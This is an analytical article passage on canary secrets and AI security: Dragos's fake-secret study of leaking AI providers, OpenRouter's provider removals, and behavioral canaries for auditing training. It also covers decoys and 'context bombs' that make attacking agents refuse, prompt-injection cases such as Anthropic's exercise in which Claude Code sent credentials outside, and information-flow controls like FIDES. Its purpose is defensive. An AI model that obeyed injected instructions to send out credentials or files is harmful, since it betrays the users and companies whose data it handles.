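For the study that Dragos published on 19 November 2026, Moore and his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November. The bait included keys to an empty account on Amazon's cloud service (AWS), passwords for remote login, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories, according to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). The team also used unique hostnames. They put each secret in one prompt to one provider, and Moore controlled the systems and accounts it gave access to. When someone used a secret, the team could therefore identify the time of the request, the model and the company that first received the secret.

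Dragos found signs of compromise at at least three hosts. In the worst case, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some of them within hours, and then made tens of thousands of requests to Amazon. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* dates this theft to the second half of October. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, adds that the thieves looked for stored files and passwords, tried to turn on AI models, and tried to add user accounts so they could return.

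The ratio of 200 keys to two million prompts, one in 10,000, isn't a leak rate, because only some of the prompts went to this host and a thief may not try every stolen key. Dragos believes the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' prompts as well, since the hosts processed them alongside the bait. That seems right, because a thief copying requests in bulk would have had no way to tell which came from Dragos. Under30CEO reports that none of the three hosts knew of the breach until Dragos told them.

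### Tracing a leak along a route

When somebody uses a key, it shows that someone along the route had the prompt, but not who, because the route may have included a router, a reseller and a host. Moore therefore sent otherwise identical requests to the same model through different resellers, with a new secret in each, and watched which secrets strangers used. Suppose three resellers forward requests to the same host, and 100 requests go through each. If the host is leaking, strangers should use secrets from all three resellers. If they use only secrets sent through the second reseller, that reseller is the more likely source.

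This takes a large number of requests. If a thief at the host tries a random 1% of the keys he steals, there is a 37% chance that he will try none of the 100 that came through a particular reseller. That reseller would then look safe even though all its prompts had leaked. With 500 requests per reseller, the chance falls below 1%. A researcher making the comparison could also blame the wrong company. If the host put each reseller's traffic on a different machine and intruders broke into only one, the reseller whose traffic was on that machine would appear to be at fault.

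UA.News reports that Moore concluded from these comparisons that some resellers had logged prompts and passed them to people who later used the test credentials. According to Cybernews, the resellers could read and keep prompts with the marketplace's standard logging features, without exploiting a vulnerability. The comparisons are good evidence of which route leaked, but weaker evidence of who used the credentials or whether the reseller's managers knew.

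The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model. Moore inferred that somebody was copying requests as they entered the host's systems. Those leaks also can't have come from a model's answers, since no model had answered the requests.

To find out which companies handled a request, the team studied nested error messages, in which one company's error contains another's, and watched which machines fetched images linked in the prompts. According to Under30CEO, they mapped about 2,000 routes this way, and hundreds included a system they could not identify. If a request leaked on one of those routes, Dragos might know which request it was without knowing every company that had handled it.

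### Links in prompts marked for zero retention

Many hosts offer "zero data retention", which *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes as not routinely storing prompts and responses after processing a request. Router customers can ask for it for individual requests.

UA.News reports that systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory visited secret links from more than half of the prompts that Moore sent to its models from July to October. For prompts marked "no data collection" or zero retention, the share was about two-thirds, so the setting does not seem to have reduced the visits. Prompts sent through some American hosts that resold the laboratory's models led to the same visits. A Czech report that also cites Ars Technica, Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití*, names MiniMax as the Chinese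 company that received data and alleges that the data reached it through AtlasCloud, Novita, StreamLake and OpenRouter. A visit to a link does not show what the visitor intended, though the report describes MiniMax as the harmful party.

A visit also doesn't always show that anyone stored the prompt. A safety filter may check links for malware while the host is still processing the request, or a model with a browsing tool may open the page to answer the question. If the prompt links to an image, a machine must fetch it before the model can process it. All of this can happen within seconds, and the company could still delete everything afterwards, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure how often companies broke their promises. But the visits matter whatever their timing to a customer who had chosen an American host, because at least the link had reached a company that the customer had not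 chosen.

Late visits are harder to explain innocently. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone or something opened links from zero-retention prompts several days after Moore's team had sent them. A visitor from China opened one link after 24 days, and several devices opened it later. Cybernews mentions visits months after a single request, and a link that ended up in an internal company chat in China. In each case, something had stored at least the link.

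The provider may have kept a canary link without storing the rest of the prompt. Security scanners keep lists of addresses to check again and may share them with other firms, so a visit three weeks later could come from a scanner that never received the prompt. A link posted in a company chat suggests that a person was looking at it, although some of the devices that opened it may have been the chat program loading previews. A lookup of the canary's hostname is even weaker evidence, since software may look up a hostname without visiting the page.

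The zero-retention setting also governs only what the host itself keeps, so it doesn't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive. Constantin (2026) quotes the remark that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside" in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*.

### What the stolen keys prove

The use of a canary key is better evidence of theft than a visit to a canary link, because a scanner that opens every link would not normally log in to Amazon. But harmless programs sometimes try keys too, and companies search public code for them. In an experiment described in SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, the security firm Permiso deliberately published an AWS key on GitHub in June 2024. Amazon automatically detected the key and warned Permiso the same day, and attackers started using it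 within minutes.

Moore's keys were not on a public page, so a harmless key-checker would have needed access to the prompts or a copy of them. Checking a key also doesn't require looking for other passwords or adding a user account. The activity UA.News describes was almost certainly not innocent, although a single login attempt might have been.

Sending the same request by several routes also helps test whether Dragos leaked the secrets itself. A thief with the team's register would have had keys from every route, but Moore traced the use of keys to particular hosts and resellers, which makes a leak from Dragos less likely.

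A defender learns much less from an unused key than from a used one. In the Permiso experiment, heavy use began only about 40 days after the leak, when strangers ran more than 75,000 prompts through the account in two days. Thieves may therefore not use a key stolen in November until the new year, so the count of three hosts is a minimum. But *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that the study doesn't show that every AI provider discloses its users' conversations.

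Dragos recommends that a company put similar bait in its own agents' prompts. But an agent that can browse may open a planted link itself, so a key is probably a better choice than a link. The company would also need to change the key often, so that it could tell from an alarm when the leak happened and by which route.

### OpenRouter's response and the hosts' accounts

OpenRouter published an incident notice on 22 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenRouter Boots Three AI Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, the company had removed three providers and notified every customer who might have been affected, and it stressed that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (each a host's entry point for one model), in some cases as a precaution. The hosts must pass validation to get the label back,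 and OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing them.

Press reports disagree about which three providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* both name Together AI, Phala and Novita, but they draw on the same BleepingComputer article, so they are not independent. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the three, and that the three companies' disclosures are not linked to the removals. A later article, *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, reports that OpenRouter had still not named them by 1 December. Although the number of disclosures matches the number of removals, the names remain an allegation without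 confirmation from OpenRouter.

The incidents themselves are less contested, because the companies have described them. ENTER.CO summarises their accounts.

| Company | Its account | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a repository credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts to three models | Samples from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that handled requests from OpenRouter to one DeepSeek model, and obtained application credentials | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
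| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |

A fourth company, Atlas Cloud, withdrew its models from OpenRouter voluntarily while it completes security tests, after an incident involving a third party.

Phala's dates fall in the same half of October as the theft of the couple of hundred keys, but that doesn't show the two were the same incident. Novita's account fits the link visits better. Its routing error lasted throughout the months when Moore recorded them, and could explain how some prompts reached a Chinese laboratory from another host. If so, the links revealed a leak that planted keys would probably have missed, because there was no thief to use them.

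### Testing whether a provider trains on documents

A late visit to a link can show that someone kept the link, but not whether the provider used the document to train a model. Providers commonly promise business customers that they won't train on their documents. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) proposes a way to check this from outside the provider for one kind of training, reinforcement learning fine-tuning.

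In this kind of training, the model writes answers and is adjusted to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model that developers train on users' ratings. A document can affect which answers score well, but the model isn't trained to reproduce the document's text, so a random string in it leaves hardly any trace. Chen and colleagues therefore plant a habit instead of a random string.

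The auditor opens an ordinary account and uploads documents that contain a random marker. With each document, she asks a question and includes an instruction to put a particular string, such as eleven random capital letters, near the start of the answer if the marker is present. She then tends to rate answers about marked documents higher when they contain the string. If the provider trains a reward model on the documents along with the questions, answers and ratings, the model can learn to score answers higher for containing the string when the marker is present. It can't learn this connection if the provider leaves out the documents, because the training data then doesn't show which ones contained the marker.

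Later the auditor tests the finished model on new documents, each in a version with the marker and a version without. For a question q, let d be the plain document, d′ the marked one, a the start of the answer and m the planted string. Her score is the average over all the documents of

log p(m | d′, q, a) − log p(m | d, q, a)

A positive score means that the marker makes the string more likely. Some providers let customers see the probabilities the model assigns to words, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for the model to write the string, which would take a very large number of answers.

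To test the method, Chen and colleagues trained 100 models for each of two tasks, half with the documents and half without. The planted conversations made up 1% of the training data. The table shows how often the audit identified the models trained on the documents when the threshold allowed it to wrongly flag 10% of the others.

| Canary and task | AUROC | Detected at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
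| Behavioral canary, answering questions | 0.756 | 67% |
| Behavioral canary, summarising meetings | 0.762 | 60% |
| Random string in the document, answering questions | 0.537 | 10% |

The random string did no better than guessing. The behavioral canary did better, but its effect was small. On average, the marker made the string about 8% more likely in the question task and 13% more likely in the summaries. The 67% figure is imprecise, with a 90% interval from 33% to 77%. It may also come from fewer models than the 50 of each kind the paper describes, since 67% of 50 is not a whole number and a later table gives 30 of each kind for the same result.

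Chen and colleagues calculate that 87% of accusations in the question task would be correct, but this assumes that half of all providers break their promise. If only 5% did, about 26% of accusations would be correct, because there would be so many more honest providers to accuse wrongly. Axelsson made the same point about intrusion alarms. A stricter threshold might help. Chen and colleagues report that detection hardly changed when the false positive rate fell from 10% to 1%, because some of the offending models had learned the habit strongly while the rest looked like honest models. But the test used at most 50 honest models, too few to measure a 1% rate with any confidence.

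An auditor would also have to supply many conversations. The effect weakened when the canary conversations made up 0.5% of the data and almost disappeared at 0.1%. Chen and colleagues cite an early OpenAI model that was fine-tuned on about 31,000 examples, of which 1% would be 310. If a provider used ten million examples, the auditor would need 100,000 conversations, and these would have to get through the provider's filtering. Attackers use the same mechanism to plant hidden behaviour in models, so a provider that screens its data for such attacks might remove the canaries without meaning to hide anything.

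The experiments used small models, with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters, and compared training on documents with training on none. They did not test training on licensed documents while excluding customers' files, which a real provider might do. Even a correct result would describe the provider's training process as a whole, so the officer could learn that a provider trains on customers' documents, but not whether the haulage contract was one of them.

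## Do canaries catch AI agents that break in?

Most of the agents described so far worked for the company whose documents they read, but an intruder can also use an AI agent. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, cites a spying campaign disclosed by Anthropic in which an AI agent carried out 80–90% of the attack by itself. Such an agent might enter a company's network with a stolen login and search for contracts and passwords. Unlike a company agent gathering material for a summary, it has no legitimate reason to touch a decoy, so touching one is suspicious again.

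Canaries catch intruding agents best when they are placed among stored credentials. A company can keep its passwords in a secret store, such as Amazon's Secrets Manager, which logs every request. The company's own agent, when repairing a server, asks for the one password it needs. An intruder's agent doesn't know which passwords exist, so it is more likely to list and read them all. A decoy password can trigger one alarm when the agent reads it and another if the agent tries to use it. The first alarm is useful only if the company's own agents don't read the decoy. In the contracts folder they do, so an alarm on reading isn't useful there.

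### A few minutes' warning

Tracebit, which sells decoys for cloud accounts, tested how early such alarms come. It had a strong interest in the answer, since it describes AI attackers as an existential threat to a company like itself. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports on 951 runs in which ten models attacked an Amazon cloud account set up for the test. The models took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator rights, though a thief who only wants files may not need them. According to Tracebit, in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, an alert reached the defender first. The median alert came 8 minutes before the agent's first critical action.

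An eight-minute lead gives software plenty of time to lock an account automatically, but it is too short for a person to read the alert and work out what it means. Alerts on Thinkst's decoy Amazon keys can take 2 to 30 minutes to arrive, which could use up the whole lead. The lead may also be shrinking. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports an October test of seven models in which agents reached at least one objective within five minutes in 41 of 71 runs, although the account contained ordinary canaries.

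### Text that makes the attacker stop

In July 2026 Tracebit tried to make the canary stop the attack as well as report it. Its *Context Bombs* (2026) describes a decoy password whose value contains a short text on a subject that AI models refuse to discuss. When the attacking agent reads the decoy, the text enters its context window. The model may then refuse to continue, or the company hosting it may cut off the request. Reading the decoy triggers the alert whether or not it contains the text.

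The test account imitated a company's production systems, with about 300 resources and deliberate mistakes that opened ten attack paths. The agents ran on two Western models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three Chinese ones, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2. Each started with a low-privilege login and instructions to act as a red team, explore fully and stay unnoticed where possible. Tracebit scored 152 runs, some with no canaries in the account and the rest with one context bomb added.

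| Result | No canary | Canary with context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Gained full administrator rights | 57% | 5% |
| Gained those rights and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| Average attack paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Opus 4.8 gained administrator rights in 93% of the runs without a canary and in none of the runs with a bomb. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed an attack path fell from 80% to 22%. Texts about dangerous biology stopped the two Western models, while texts in Chinese about politically sensitive subjects worked best on the Chinese models. Most texts that caused a refusal in a short prompt didn't cause one in the middle of an attack, when the context window already held tens of thousands of other tokens.

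The July test had no runs with a plain canary, so the table can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the decoy. The October test suggests that the text made the difference. Its baseline account contained ordinary canaries, and agents still reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs, though the models and objectives were not the same as in July. (Tracebit's sales summary of the October test presents those 70 successes as attacks with "No alert", which is odd for an account with canaries in it.)

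Press coverage also overstated how often the alerts went off. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that they went off in all cases, but Tracebit claims only that no run completed an attack path without setting off a canary. This can only apply to the runs that had a canary, and agents completed a path in just 15% of those. If about half of the 152 runs had a canary, the claim is based on around eleven successful attacks.

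A context bomb may also come too late to prevent a leak. Tracebit found that agents could complete one or two lesser actions before they reached the decoy, and its list of lesser actions includes reading specific protected data. An agent that went straight for the haulage contract might read it before looking at any password.

Tracebit has not tested models with their safeguards removed. Such a model might carry on, because the text would have no refusal to trigger. It would still set off the alert by reading the decoy.

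All these figures come from Tracebit, which began offering canaries with context bombs in the week it published the results. A buyer would have to keep its own agents away from the bombs, since one in the contracts folder could also stop an agent summarizing contracts for an employee. Tracebit suggests choosing a text that affects only models the buyer doesn't use.

### Earlier traps

The idea of using context bombs for defence is older than Tracebit's work, though Tracebit believed nobody had done it before. In 2024, reworr r and Dmitrii Volkov, working with Palisade Research, deployed bait servers to detect hacking agents built on language models. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) presented Mantis, a system that sets up decoys and uses prompt injection against the agents that attack them. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) listed triggering a model's refusals among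 15 techniques for defending a network against AI agents.

Most of those techniques are misinformation. The researchers planted text in places an attacking agent would read, such as logs, filenames and web pages, to hide real targets or send the agent after false ones. PentestGPT, an attacking agent running on GPT-4o, attacked 11 practice machines of the kind used in hacking contests. It attacked each one three times without these traps and three times with ten of them in place. The paper reports 14 successful break-ins in 33 attempts without traps and none in 33 with them, which it calls a 100% success rate for the traps. But even without traps, the agent never broke into four of the machines, including the two hardest, so the test shows a benefit on only seven.

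Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also designed lures to reveal whether an intruder was a machine. One was an email with a link that had "thisIsATrap" in its address. They expected a skilled human to avoid it, but the agents often followed it. Another was a password with special characters that a language model reads differently from what a person sees on the screen. The model and the person would copy different passwords, so defenders can tell from a login attempt which of them read the file. Some of these characters worked consistently on all four models tested.

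When the researchers tested most of the techniques one at a time, success rates averaged between 55% and 68%, depending on the model. For the misinformation techniques, success meant that the planted text got into the agent's notes, which doesn't necessarily stop an attack. All the models date from 2024.

### Decoy tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Zeltser suggests adding a fake entry to an agent's list of tools, and in *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* he builds the server behind it. The server is called "vault" and offers tools for reading secrets and querying a production database.

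The server sends an alert when a program connects, requests the list of tools, or uses a tool. A request for the list shows only that a program is exploring the server, while a tool call also includes arguments, such as the name of the key the intruder wanted. The server can return a canary Amazon key, which triggers another alert if the intruder uses it.

Zeltser calls any interaction with the decoy a "high-confidence signal". This is true only if the decoy entry is disabled for the company's own agent, which would otherwise connect to it at the start of every session and set off a false alert. An intruder who hijacks that agent will probably not set off the alert, because the entry is still disabled in the agent's settings.

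Zeltser's design is a proof of concept without measurements. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* provides some evidence that attackers target tool servers. It describes attacks on decoy AI services, including one that connects agents to their tools. Attackers exploited flaws in that service and installed a cryptocurrency miner. Nothing in the account shows that the attackers were AI agents.

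### Do capable agents recognise decoys?

*Hacking the Hackers* summarises an experiment by Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3.ai. They gave 21 models 174 samples of what an attacker might see, such as file listings and web traffic, and asked which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. The models marked traps as worth attacking 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human red-teamers.

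Even when a model named the trap in its reasoning, it marked the trap for attack 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 named the trap 98% of the time and took the bait 73% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick named it only 10% of the time and took the bait 68% of the time. The bait didn't distract the models from real weaknesses, which they found more often than the humans did (78% against 44%).

The test can't support the white paper's conclusion that a well-placed canary catches even the most advanced models. Each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory, as hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*. A model also risks nothing by marking a line in the test, whereas an agent that logs in with a fake password may lose its access.

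Agents seem to act on their suspicions more in live attacks. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in the test with ten models, agents were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes if their instructions warned of possible deception. hrbrmstr notes that this conflicts with the Horizon3.ai results and that nobody has yet explained the difference.

Cox thought the finding was of little use to defenders, because they don't write the attacker's instructions. By October Tracebit had delivered the warning another way, by planting a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries. Four of the models reached an objective in 39 of 40 baseline runs, but in only 2 of 40 with the report in place. Some agents accepted the warning and stopped early, while real targets were still open to them.

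Ayzenshteyn and colleagues measured how this kind of caution affects an attacking agent. Their traps worked 84% of the time on a GPT-4o agent that had not been warned about them. When the agent's instructions described the traps, the figure fell to 1%, but the agent also rejected 94% of harmless inputs, which made it useless as an attacker. A majority vote among several detectors worked better for the attacker, with the traps succeeding 14% of the time and the agent rejecting 25% of harmless inputs. At that 14% rate, an agent that met ten traps would fall for at least one about 78% of the time, if the encounters were independent.

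A cautious agent avoids far fewer real targets by mistake when the decoy is a standard product with known signs. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, found that the attacking agent correctly identified 97% of decoy servers when told what to look for, up from 19%, while it mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. A random reference in one company's contract has no such published signs. Tracebit warns that AI could also spot a canary because nobody has used it, for instance if it hasn't been opened for six months, but gives no measurements.

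Better models may be harder to fool. In the October test, Tracebit combined nine kinds of trap, and agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs. OpenAI's Astra had eight of those successes in its ten runs, though the traps increased its average time per run from 9 minutes to 81. These results measure whether the traps stopped the agents, so Astra may still have set off many alarms before reaching its objectives.

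None of these experiments tested whether an intruder's agent can pick out a fake contract in a folder of genuine ones, or counted the real AI intruders that canaries have caught.

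## Does an alarm mean that there was a prompt injection?

An alarm on the haulage contract doesn't show that anyone hid instructions in the folder. A canary detects only that marked text has arrived somewhere it doesn't belong. A prompt injection can cause that, but so can other things, and an injection can also have effects that a canary doesn't detect. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because of a model's mistake or an injection. The request that reaches the proxy may look the same in all three cases.

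### Four runs on the contracts folder

Suppose a supplier hides instructions in his own contract. The agent follows them and sends the haulage contract, including its footer, to his server, and the proxy finds HX-7Q2M-94TD-KW3P. An injection did cause this alarm, but the reference identifies the haulage contract, which the supplier wanted, and the instructions are in his own contract, so the security officer would find none if she searched the haulage contract.

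If the instructions ask for a price list that nobody has marked, the proxy finds no canary and raises no alarm. Marking every file in the folder would help, but the agent may also have access to emails and database records that have no footer.

The instructions might instead tell the agent to replace the haulage firm's bank details with the supplier's, or to delete a competitor's contract. Nothing leaves the sandbox, so a canary system that caught every leak would still raise no alarm. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) mentions a milder case, in which instructions in an email make the agent return an empty summary.

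In the fourth run, the haulage contract leaks although nobody has hidden any instructions. The employee may have given the agent the wrong address, or a provider may have misrouted the prompt, as Novita did. The agent may also share more than it should. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. One from Priya previews the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. The agent has read both emails and may put Priya's figures in its reply to Marco.

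Some leaks are hard to classify. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic calls this a direct prompt injection because the attacker's instructions arrived through the user. The agent was doing what its user had asked, but a canary among the credentials would have raised the same alarm as in an indirect injection.

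### Eighty alarms in a million sessions

How strongly an alarm points to an injection depends on how common each kind of run is. The figures here are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that agents complete a million sessions and that 100 of them contain an injection. In 30 of those 100, a canary leaks and raises an alarm. In another 50 sessions, a canary leaks for some other reason. The officer gets 80 alarms, and the probability that a given alarm comes from a session with an injection is

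P(injection | alarm) = 30 / (30 + 50) = 37.5%

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that there was no injection. Of the 999,920 sessions without an alarm, 70 contain an injection, so the chance of an injection falls only from 100 in a million to about 70 in a million.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Alarms from injections | Other alarms | Share of alarms from injections | Injections per million sessions without an alarm |
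|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 50 | 37.5% | 70 |
| Every injection leaks a canary | 100 | 50 | 66.7% | 0 |
| 1,000 injections | 300 | 50 | 85.7% | 700 |
| 10 injections | 3 | 50 | 5.7% | 7 |
| 5 leaks from other causes | 30 | 5 | 85.7% | 70 |
| 500 leaks from other causes | 30 | 500 | 5.7% | 70 |

Even if canaries were so good that every injection leaked one, a third of the alarms would still have another cause. The number of injections and the number of other leaks can each change that share much more, and a tenfold error in either number has an equally large effect.

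Of the two assumptions, the number of other leaks is probably the less safe. At 200 runs a day, the contracts folder would take about 19 years to reach a million sessions, so 50 other leaks would mean fewer than three a year. That count also leaves out ordinary false positives, such as a link preview or a log sent to a monitoring service. One of these a month would add about 227 alarms over that period, and the share of alarms caused by injections would fall to about 10%, which again illustrates Axelsson's point about rare intrusions.

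The last column depends mainly on how many injections leak a canary, and hardly on the other leaks. The assumed rate of 30% happens to match the share of public attacks that the canary search detected in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, but the actual rate could be much lower for an agent that mostly writes summaries.

### Working back to the cause

An alarm is still a good reason to investigate. On the original assumptions, it raises the probability of an injection from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 8. All 80 alarms also come from real leaks, which the officer would want to know about whatever their cause. She needs to know the cause to decide what to do next, because a misaddressed contract requires contacting the recipient, while an injection means a hostile document is still in the folder.

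She can first look at where the data was sent. Suppose that 25 of the 30 leaks caused by injections go to unknown servers, but only 10 of the other 50 do. Then 71% of the alarms about unknown servers would come from injections, compared with only 11% of the alarms about known ones.

Once she has found the run, she can check the session's log to see what was in the agent's context window before it made the request. If the supplier's contract contains a paragraph telling AI agents to send him files, she has probably found the cause. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a monitor called AgentWatcher that automates this step by tracing a violation back to the tool call or text that triggered it. The agent might have ignored the paragraph and leaked the contract by mistake, so the officer could also repeat the run several times in a closed test environment, with and without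 the supplier's contract, and compare the results.

Anthropic warns that once hostile content has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, with "no after-the-fact signal to find". That is true of a log that records the agent's calls but not the text it read. But if the call contains a canary, even such a log contains a signal, and the officer at least knows which session to examine.

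To find the cause she also needs the text, so the company has to store another copy of the contracts, along with any hostile instructions in them. Those instructions can still be dangerous. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack, and then somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The staff added a canary string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

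### Labels that travel with the data

Before a tool runs, information-flow control checks where data came from and where it is going. FIDES, a system of this kind built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter labels. It is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it. For a text z made from x and y,

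readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

In the email example, Alex and Priya are allowed to read Priya's message, and Alex and Marco are allowed to read Marco's. Only Alex is allowed to read both, so the agent needs somebody's approval to send Marco a reply based on both messages. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the agent could have sent the reply without approval.

FIDES checks two kinds of policy before a tool call. One allows a consequential action, such as changing a record, only if no untrusted data has influenced it. The other lets the agent send data only to people allowed to read it.

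Together these policies cover all four runs on the contracts folder. The list of readers stops the supplier from receiving the haulage contract or the unmarked price list, since neither check needs a planted string. It would also stop a paraphrase, because the label depends on what the model has read, not on the words it writes. The integrity policy stops the agent from changing the bank details. If the employee gives the wrong address, the list of readers can catch the mistake even though there is no attacker.

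A system may require only one of the two checks to pass before data goes out, as in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), so that a user can deliberately send a document to somebody new. This assumes that if no untrusted data influenced the decision, the user meant it. That would have been wrong in Anthropic's phishing exercise. FIDES normally treats the user's message as trusted, so if the credentials file was also trusted, the agent could have sent it. Requiring both checks would have stopped the theft, but it would also stop the employee from sending the haulage contract to a new auditor until somebody updated the list of readers.

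A failed integrity check doesn't prove that there was an injection either. Outside suppliers wrote at least parts of the forty contracts, so a cautious company would label them all untrusted. The check would then fail even without an injection, as soon as the agent had read a contract and tried to change a record. The failure shows only that an outsider could have influenced the agent. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced an experimental release of FIDES, says that FIDES records the labels and the policy decision for each call. The officer could still use those records to see whether untrusted text was in the agent's context when it acted.

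To avoid stopping every such run, FIDES can keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. If the employee asks for a summary of the contracts by email, the software stores the contracts' text under a variable name and gives the planning model only that name. The planning model then calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the text. The software stores the summary under another name, which the planning model passes to the mail tool to send to the employee. Instructions hidden in a contract could still spoil the summary, but they couldn't change who receives it. If the next step depends on something in the contracts, the planning model can request a yes-or-no answer, which is too short to hold an attacker's instructions.

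The guarantee covers only data that the agent passes on directly. Suppose the agent writes to the haulage firm only when its price is the highest in the folder. The firm can then infer from any message that its price is the highest, even if the message contains nothing about prices. Costa and colleagues exclude such inferences from the guarantee because preventing them would block too much legitimate work, and a canary wouldn't detect them either.

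Developers also have to assign the labels correctly. Microsoft's experimental release treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the tool that reads the contracts, the software would let the agent send them anywhere.

### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which contains simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks as well as attacks. The table shows how many tasks three agents, all using GPT-4o, completed without attacks.

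| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text let FIDES complete some of the tasks it had been failing, except in travel, but it still completed only about half as many banking and Slack tasks as the unprotected agent. Its travel score rose to 68% with o1, a stronger model. Both models are now old, so the loss may be smaller with newer ones.

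In the tests with attacks, 152 injections succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES with label checks, after the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. This result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had labelled every data field used in the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, while a company would have to guess which fields an attacker might use.

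FIDES is supposed to block some of the lost tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an injection makes an agent do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents may have good reasons to follow outside documentation or to release some sensitive information. For example, an agent that renews the haulage contract may have to send a notice to the address given in the contract.

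Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to label-based systems, because somebody usually has to approve an unprotected agent's consequential actions. In their tests with o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed permission for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1%. PRUDENTIA tells the agent about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them.

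PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of each job separately. This saves nine interruptions, but a user who vouches for a hostile email lets all its instructions through. The researchers assume that users would catch attacks when asked. That may be optimistic, since Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them.

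Labels can also spread until they restrict most of what a system does. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They simulated tasks of 20 tool calls shared among five agents. Any agent that handled sensitive data kept the sensitive label from then on. With four sensitive calls, the share of calls with that label was about five percentage points higher when messages went through a central agent than when the agents that needed to communicate were linked directly. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. The simulation used no language model and counted only labelled calls, so it doesn't measure how many real tasks would fail.

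*APPA* (2026) describes a system that tries to recover when a check fails instead of abandoning the task. The system kept a utility of 64.2% to 91% in tests that included simulated company work, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%.

### Lists of permitted destinations

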